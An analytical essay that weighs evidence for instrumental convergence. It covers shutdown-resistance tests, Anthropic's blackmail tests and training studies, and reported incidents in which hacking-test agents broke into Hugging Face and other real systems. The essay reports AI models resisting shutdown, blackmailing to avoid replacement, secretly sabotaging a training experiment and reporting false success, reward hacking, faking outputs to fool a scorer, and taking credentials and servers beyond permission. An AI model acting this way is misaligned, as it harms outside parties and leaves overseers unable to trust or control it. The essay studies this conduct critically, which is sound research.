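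He expects little opposition to EA-1 and EA-2, and gives four reasons to doubt the step to EA-3.

No model in Palisade's test was about to cause a catastrophe, or any significant harm. An agent that ignores a shutdown to finish some mathematics might obey at once if people were in danger. A defender of EA-3 can answer that nobody could ethically run the catastrophic version, and that an agent may not recognize the danger or believe a warning about it. Biyani and colleagues offer a mild example of such disbelief. In one request, they told the agent that a company's live service had failed and needed the agent's resources. Models that didn't comply usually questioned whether the emergency was real. But this answer shows only how resistance in a catastrophe could happen, which falls short of EA-3's claim that it probably will.

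Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. The robot test and *ShutdownMod* have since weakened this objection somewhat. Chin also cites earlier tests by Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a system monitoring it in about 5% of runs, and in under 1% when the researchers removed wording that urged it to pursue its goal. Anthropic's blackmail tests are another example. These studies differ in method, but most of them deliberately create a conflict between a model's task and human control, so they provide little evidence of how often such conflicts arise or end badly in ordinary use.

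He also objects that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which people already considered unusually unsafe, and that results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair objection for the tests in which models were told to allow shutdown, but at baseline o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. EA-3 is also a claim about only *some* leading systems. If one widely used agent in thirteen resisted during a catastrophe, the good behaviour of the other twelve might not help.

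Thorstad's last reason is that clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's experiments. A defender can reply that someone has to foresee a conflict to write a clear instruction about it, and that even a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. But developers can put a general rule about shutdown in every prompt and train models to follow it, which is the kind of intervention EA-3 assumes away.

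The replies to the second and third objections are good, but they mainly strengthen EA-2. The step to EA-3 still depends on how agents respond when they understand that continuing would do enormous harm, and these tests provide almost no evidence about that.

### What the design can test

Palisade's design builds in three of the coffee argument's six premises. The first of these is knowledge that shutdown is coming, which the warning provides. The second is a means of resisting, which the researchers provide by giving the model access to the shutdown mechanism. *The Law of Stop* notes that a model's resistance takes effect only when a program executes the model's output, so engineers could make the second premise false by denying that program access to the mechanism. The third is that resistance has little downside, since no one in the test retaliates.

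The design tests the goal premise, because the researchers vary how strongly they ask for obedience. A simple request was nearly always enough for o3 and GPT-5, but usually not for Grok 4. The design partly tests the training premise, since all thirteen models came from real training and differed widely, but comparing finished models can't show which part of training made the difference. The planning premise is harder to judge. ScienceAlert reports that Grok 4 sometimes checked whether its interference had worked before it carried on, which looks like planning, but a trained habit of getting past obstacles could produce the same behaviour without any comparison of consequences. The scale premise belongs to the paperclip argument and isn't one of the six. The design can't test it, because a model has no use for more power once it has finished a set of mathematics problems.

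In the coffee model's terms, shutdown before the end is certain, so p is 1, and the cost c is close to 0. A language model should therefore resist unless it gives obedience almost as much weight as finishing the task. Five of the thirteen models allowed the shutdown without any instruction to do so. If all thirteen had, that would have counted heavily against the argument as a prediction about trained systems, though neither result could refute its arithmetic. A defender can say that training gave the five models enough respect for shutdown, but then training doesn't reliably produce agents that fit the goal premise.

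If the models had resisted as often after submitting their answers as before, that would have counted against the argument's explanation, because they couldn't have been resisting to finish the task. A survival drive or imitation would have explained the resistance better. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built a similar comparison into their office tasks. The agent may take a shortcut in two variants, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one. An agent that took the shortcut equally often in both wouldn't be taking it because it was useful.

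The coffee model also predicts that agents should resist shutdown less often when resisting is slower, riskier or more damaging to the task. A test would vary these drawbacks while keeping the instructions fixed. The comparisons reported so far mostly change the wording of the instructions or the timing of the shutdown, so they don't settle whether the prediction is correct.

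## The blackmail tests and the influence of stories about AI

In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*. The paper describes a staged test in which a model could keep working by threatening a man, rather than by tampering with a computer as in Palisade's tests.

Chin describes how researchers gave 16 models, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and that he was having an affair. Anthropic had already described a similar test in the system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude 4. In the passage that the software developer Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a new AI system is about to replace Claude Opus 4, which often threatens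 to reveal the affair if the replacement goes ahead.

Several other models also tried blackmail. Most of the 16 models tested engaged in blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some versions of the test. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this behaviour less common but didn't stop it. Anthropic stressed that it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use.

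Rates of blackmail and other misbehavior vary a lot with the model and the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's later account of what caused the misbehavior, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a blackmail rate of 65% for one experimental model before they changed its training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

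### A successor with the same goal

The coffee robot resists shutdown because nobody will fetch the coffee if the robot is off. If another robot will fetch it just as well, the first has no such reason to resist.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it stays on, and that blackmail is sure to prevent its replacement but has side effects that reduce the total to 95. If its successor will abandon the goal, accepting replacement achieves 0, so the AI blackmails. If the successor will pursue the same goal equally well, accepting replacement achieves 100, so the AI should accept it. It should prefer to be replaced if the successor is better at the job. An AI that blackmailed anyway would need some other reason. It might value its own survival, distrust what people told it about the successor, or be repeating something it had learned from texts.

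Many versions of the test give the AI two reasons to resist. In one that Kutasov and colleagues quote from, the AI's stated goal is to serve American interests, but the company's new leadership has other priorities. Shutdown would end both the AI and its project. One model reasoned that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it should use the affair as leverage. This reasoning is almost exactly the coffee argument, but blackmail in this version can't show which of the two losses motivated the model.

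Researchers can separate the effects of the replacement threat and the goal conflict by varying each independently. An AI whose successor shares its goals stands to lose only its own existence, so means-end reasoning predicts little resistance. If the company keeps the AI running but abandons its project, the AI still has a reason to interfere.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. It also counts against the simplest role-play explanation, that the model recognises an obvious fiction and plays along. If that were right, the model should blackmail more often when its reasoning treats the situation as a test.

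But the comparison doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The model wrote both the remark and the threat, and both may have had the same cause. Characters in thrillers rarely wonder whether they are in a test, so a model that was continuing a thriller would tend to treat the situation as real and also to threaten blackmail.

To test how a model's beliefs affect its behavior, researchers need to change those beliefs and leave everything else alone. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to do this by training small models on documents about thousands of invented facts. They put each fact in a special tag before its document, so that a model would learn to treat whatever was in the tag as true. With the scenarios from Anthropic's study, the tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same statement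 in ordinary instructions or editing the scenario. One reason they give is that small models often act as if they believe what the prompt tells them, even without the tag. More capable models, the ones whose suspicions matter, are harder to convince.

Not all newer models fit the pattern Chin describes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models into a simulated AI laboratory, where each model learned that a team was about to run a training experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, so that the experiment changed nothing, and then reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered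 openly.

Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It also secretly sabotaged the experiment more often than any other model. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and had refined this one partly on Gemini, so the rates don't show which model is worst in general.

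According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail on the original test. Lynch and colleagues say that later Claude system cards also report substantial progress. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5, despite scoring nearly zero for blackmail, still misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike its training. Models trained after the test was published in June 2025 may also have been trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose basic training came before publication.

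### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this type of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were delighted when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later went through recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

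Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want. They argue that this research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies more than the evidence supports. They don't deny that future AI systems might scheme, and they credit some studies with good controls.

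They point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, the study shows that a model can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived situation. They also think much of the alarm comes from the cover story. A model told to recommend dessert A but given information that dessert B is better may waver between them. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down may waver in the same way, but only the second result makes people worry about human extinction.

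Defenders of such tests can answer that testers are often trying to refute a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its developer's rules. One clear violation refutes such a claim, however strange the circumstances. Summerfield and colleagues reply to a related defence of anecdotes with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. A single bad call could be a mistake, so we would need to see a pattern before calling the player a cheat. This is a good reply when researchers have only a few striking transcripts. It is weaker against a blackmail rate of 65%, which can't be due to chance, though the scenario may still have produced it.

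*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that these experiments lack realism and hypotheses, but holds that they still point to concerning behaviour, and proposes monitoring real incidents as a remedy. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people", which suggests that realism was never the main aim. If so, the test is closer to an illustration than to a forecast. It still showed more than the coffee story could, because a real model might have declined to blackmail anyone.

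Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model which can scheme but has no tendency to do so is much less dangerous, because people can tell it what to do. The blackmail study casts some doubt on this, since some models still blackmailed after the researchers told them not to.

### A familiar plot

Summerfield and colleagues also compare language models to actors. A good actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, but this doesn't tell us how the actor behaves off stage. The models' training texts include film scripts and novels in which a computer turns on the people who want to switch it off, as well as essays by researchers explaining why a real one might. When a test describes an AI about to be shut down, an executive with a secret and a deadline at the end of the day, a model may continue the story the way such stories usually go.

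Kutasov and colleagues now favour an explanation of this kind. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that agents use. They think Claude hadn't learned how to behave as an agent with access to a company's email, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters before its safety training.

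The model's written reasoning can't settle whether this is right. A fictional computer often explains that it must stay on to complete its mission, so a model that was only continuing the plot could produce the same means-end reasoning as one that had worked it out for itself. The two explanations do make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the test:

| Change | If the model reasons from its goal | If the model continues a familiar plot |
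|---|---|---|
| The successor has the same goal | Blackmail nearly disappears | Blackmail continues if the scene still looks familiar |
| The AI has a different name | No change | The rate may change, because names suggest different characters |
| A dull cover story replaces the dramatic one | No change | Less blackmail |
| Training includes stories about admirable AIs | No change, unless the stories alter its goals | Less blackmail |

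Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The name should not matter to an agent that is only working out how to reach its goal. But the rate of misbehavior was still quite high under the name Claude, so playing a different character can't be the whole explanation.

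### Changing what models read

The most direct way to test the influence of stories is to train otherwise similar models on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most texts about AI, along with texts about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

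The researchers then described thousands of situations to the models and offered two actions in each, one of them bad. The bad action would help with many goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Some of the situations matched ones in the added documents, and others didn't.

| What the model had read about AI | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
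|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI texts removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that texts about AI affect how a model says an AI would act. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. A model that guessed at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 51% is barely above chance. The bad examples also made no difference on the questions that didn't match them.

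All four models were then trained to follow instructions and avoid some kinds of harm. With a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. But the model trained with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in later training. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting as an agent, which their models were too weak to do.

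In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. For an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on artificial documents that discussed this behaviour without showing examples of it. Some documents claimed that Claude often reward hacks, and others that it never does. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the "often" documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the "never" documents. One of the other models showed no increase, and realistic further training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the program that graded the model's code. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

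Those documents may still have had a lasting effect. In a further experiment, ordinary training first made reward-seeking rare, and the researchers then rewarded the models for hacking. All of them learned to hack, but the ones that had read that Claude does so reasoned about reward much more often. So texts may suggest a character that rewards later bring out.

Kutasov and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the blackmail test. They trained a model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The plot explanation predicts this result, but the training could have worked even if that explanation is wrong. The stories also described the characters' reasons for acting well, so they may have changed what the model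 valued as well as which plot it expected.

Another of their results points towards values. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave thoughtful advice. No AI in these conversations was in danger of shutdown, yet 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of training on scenarios like the test. When the researchers used test-like scenarios, training on transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but transcripts in which it also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%.

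Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether reinforcement learning had taught Claude to misbehave. They doubt it, partly because their models behaved better as this training went on. But their experiment used reinforcement learning meant to make models harmless, so it provides little evidence about training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks, which Palisade suspects is the cause of the problem.

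### Can a scenario confirm itself?

A theory normally gains support when its prediction comes true, because the result would have been less likely if the theory were false. Stories about AI can weaken this support by making the result likely even if the theory is false.

Take the theory that capable agents work out for themselves that they should avoid shutdown, and suppose that someone gives it a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, this person expects a model to blackmail with probability 60%. If it is false, and models have never read about rebellious machines, they expect blackmail with probability only 5%. Seeing blackmail should then raise their confidence in the theory from 20% to 75%. But if they think that such stories alone would make blackmail 50% likely, the same observation should raise it only to about 23%. (The numbers are invented.)

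The Next Web responds to the claim that Claude was only playing an evil AI by arguing that "the cost is the same". This is right about the harm. If an AI agent with a real email account sends a threat copied from science fiction, the victim still receives it. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The last customers in the queue lose their savings, even though the failure doesn't show that the bank was unsound when the rumour began.

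The cause still matters for predicting what agents will do. If they are imitating the plots of stories, they should misbehave mostly in situations that resemble those plots, and training them on better texts should help. If they are reasoning from their goals, they could resist shutdown during any routine task it would interrupt, and this could become more common as they get better at planning.

Agents trained without any text about AIs resisting shutdown would provide better evidence for means-end reasoning. The coin-collecting agents of Cullen, Thornley and colleagues were trained on no text, and they still learned to prolong their games. This gives the theory some support, but only from tiny worlds where prolonging the game had repeatedly earned the agents more coins. A stronger test would remove such texts from the training data of a capable language model, as Tice and colleagues did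 with a small one, and then check whether the model still resisted shutdown when acting as an agent.

One forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, cites the experiment by Hu and colleagues to warn that describing AI threats on the public internet may make AI systems more likely to carry them out. So far the evidence gives only weak support for secrecy. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples helped much more than removing texts about AI, and many of those examples openly described the dangerous option, which the AI considered and then turned down.

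## Incidents in which AI agents took access or resources without permission

In the blackmail tests, researchers invented the emails, the affair and the deadline. Nobody stages a real incident, so if an AI agent breaks into someone's computers while doing other work, a contrived plot can't be the reason.

Nobody controls the conditions of an incident. Palisade could change one sentence in its test instructions and run the test another thousand times, but incident investigators have a single complicated series of events, no comparison group, and often no way to know how many similar runs ended without trouble. The public also depends on companies to admit what happened. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Known incidents can show that a behavior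 occurs outside staged tests, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it occurs.

The two best-documented cases, at OpenAI and Anthropic, have another limitation. Both happened while the companies were measuring how well their models could hack, so the agents had orders to attack something. The companies had also switched off safeguards they use in their public products.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

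In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it got the flag another way. OpenAI meant the agents to work without contact with each other or the internet.

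Some of the tasks (30–40%, according to ExploitGym's makers) are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found a place where they could leave each other messages. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating these agents for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

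According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, took login credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also ran the attack from a computer that somebody else was renting. This was resource acquisition in the ordinary sense, since nobody had given the agents any of this access, data or computing power.

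OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Part of this difference may arise because an agent that solves its task has less time to find the board. Still, the difference fits the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, in which models took more shortcuts when the researchers blocked the permitted way of finishing.

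Unlike fetching one coffee, an impossible task can never be finished, so an agent that doesn't give up always has a use for more access. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a correction to one early account softened its wording about answer keys.

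METR came to a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the paper about ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. So they wanted to know how the scorer worked, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. An AI model looked for the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most gave several:

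| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. These counts are unreliable, because METR didn't check them in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The counts can't settle whether METR or OpenAI is right about the main motive, but according to both, most of the agents were trying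 to pass their tests.

The access served the assigned task only in that it might have helped an agent get a passing score. It didn't involve using the specified flaw, which was the point of the exercise. METR believes the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about. Hundreds of agents broke into a company because they wrongly believed the check was on, so an agent that reasons well from a false belief can do as much damage as one that is right about its situation.

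Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. METR describes them as broadly hoping that something interesting would turn up, and about two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted credentials or infrastructure in general. The incident comes closest to Bostrom's thesis here, because the agents were gathering access before they had a definite use for it.

### How the six premises fare

The six premises concern shutdown, but they are easy to adapt to resources. The agent must know that it lacks something useful, be able to get it, and care too little about permission to hold back.

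One agent's reasoning gives unusually direct evidence of planning. The agent had prepared a trick to interfere with the scorer, but dropped it after estimating that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% to the agent's own task. The robot in the coffee model weighs benefit against risk in the same way.

The agents were clearly able to break in, since they found several previously unreported security flaws. The risk to them was low because OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until July 20, a week after it ended, and an agent with an impossible task had little to lose anyway.

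The incident also supports the goal premise. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, models seemed unsure which instruction took priority, but these agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. A few agents showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because this would have meant manipulating a real person. So the agents gave some weight to other people's interests, but usually not enough to change what they did.

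OpenAI went back through its training records, so the incident bears on the training premise in a way that comparisons of finished models can't. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer until it found a way to take control of it, changed the time, and received its reward. OpenAI found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The rewards reinforced breaking into things, though nobody intended them to. This is strong evidence that real training can make the goal premise true of a model. It is less clear how far it applies to models that developers haven't trained to be so persistent.

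### Runs that ended early

The incident provides little evidence of shutdown resistance. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, and saw no sign that they had expected it, so they had no chance to resist. The next day Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. One guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that its key no longer worked. A week later, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its own systems. OpenAI mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent this. Spare accounts could make agents harder to lock out, but the report doesn't say that the agents created these for that reason.

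METR found frequent reasoning about how to evade automatic security checks, but very little about hiding from people. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents said they were meant to fool the scorer. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human to what was going on.

Some agents chose to end their own runs. An experiment on the scorer or on the program under attack could crash the agent that tried it, so coordinators recruited volunteers, preferably ones with little time left. One agent with a very large budget remaining hesitated, but concluded that sacrificing itself was rational because its own prospects were probably close to zero.

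A coffee robot wouldn't volunteer for an experiment that would end its own run. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and such an experiment has a 10% chance of finding a trick that lets 100 others pass. If the agent cares only about its own result, it should carry on, because a 2% chance is better than none. If it values each of the others' passes as much as its own, it should volunteer, because the experiment is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected passes. The agents that volunteered seem to have given some weight to the success of others, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which models worked together in teams.

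This behaviour is evidence against a general drive to survive. It fits better with Russell's view that survival is only a means, since these agents gave it up when they thought doing so would achieve more. Similarly, the agent that started the message board handed over its notes when it met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. We would expect this from an agent that treats survival as a means, because its successor had the same goal.

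### Three breaches at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. Most runs may have given the models neither a motive nor an opportunity to do this, so we can infer little from that rate about how they behave when they have both.

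The models were again looking for flags, this time on fictional companies' networks. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

One fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one, where it took credentials and got into a database. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic later explains that models carried on because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it reports this assumption in only two of the four runs.

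Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. To open an account with the library, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried several ways to get the money and all of them failed, but then it found a free email service and no longer needed it. This is almost a textbook case of an instrumental goal, because the model sought money only to get a phone number. The scale premise requires that the model would also have had a use for far more money, and there is no sign of that.

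The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Claude behaved better in the blackmail tests when it treated the situation as a test, but in this incident the same belief made Mythos 5's behavior worse. It reasoned early on that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. Training a model to behave well only when it thinks the consequences are real would not solve this problem.

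In all three incidents, the models used the access to pursue their assigned task as they understood it. The incidents support the planning and means premises. They support the goal premise less than the Hugging Face attack does, because the models mostly didn't know they were harming anyone, though Opus 4.7 is an exception. Anthropic says none of the models deliberately tried to escape its test environment. It doesn't describe anyone trying to stop a run in progress, so the incidents provide no evidence about shutdown resistance.

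### Useful access or a trained habit

Believers in instrumental convergence can point out that agents with harmless aims, such as passing a test, sought credentials, computing power and money that nobody had offered them. No one had programmed the agents to want these things. The agents took them because they seemed useful, as Omohundro said the chess robot would.

Others can blame the developers for setting poor limits and rewarding success too freely. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' values. OpenAI had plenty of warning. In May, during training, agents that couldn't reach a file began leaving each other notes and found a way onto the internet. In late June, other agents took control of an internal software store. A security alert led OpenAI's staff to this activity on June 27, but the people on call advised that the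 test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Garfinkel had expected competent systems to fail in small ways before they failed in large ones, and these systems did. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

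An OpenAI experiment also supports the view that the limits were to blame. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that adding the standing instructions and software from its public products can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and favour OpenAI's own products, and its report doesn't name the model tested. But the agents in July also had a clear limit in their instructions, and many of them understood it and ignored it.

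The two explanations largely overlap. Training may have taught the agents to care too little about permission, and means-end reasoning may then have led them to whatever access looked useful. That would be the narrow, task-specific kind of instrumental convergence discussed in the debate over Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments. The explanations still differ on what would happen if developers fixed the rewards. The behaviour should mostly disappear if the agents were acting on a habit that training had rewarded, but it should keep coming back if they work out afresh that access is useful whenever a task is hard enough. In that case, more capable models should also be better at getting access.

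Researchers could test whether agents seek access because it is useful or out of habit by giving them the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, with convincing evidence that nothing outside it could affect their scores. The first kind of agent should then leave other systems alone, while the second should keep probing. The July records contain slight evidence that one agent sought access because it was useful. This agent, one of the main coordinators, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest in the break-in when other agents found no connection. But its run ended soon afterwards, and METR can't rule out that it had reached the end of its budget.

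Another test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward out-of-bounds probing in only one. OpenAI found that probing increased during training, but this doesn't replace the comparison, because a model may also get better at planning as it trains. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR's own investigation at OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The investigators also couldn't question the research model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.
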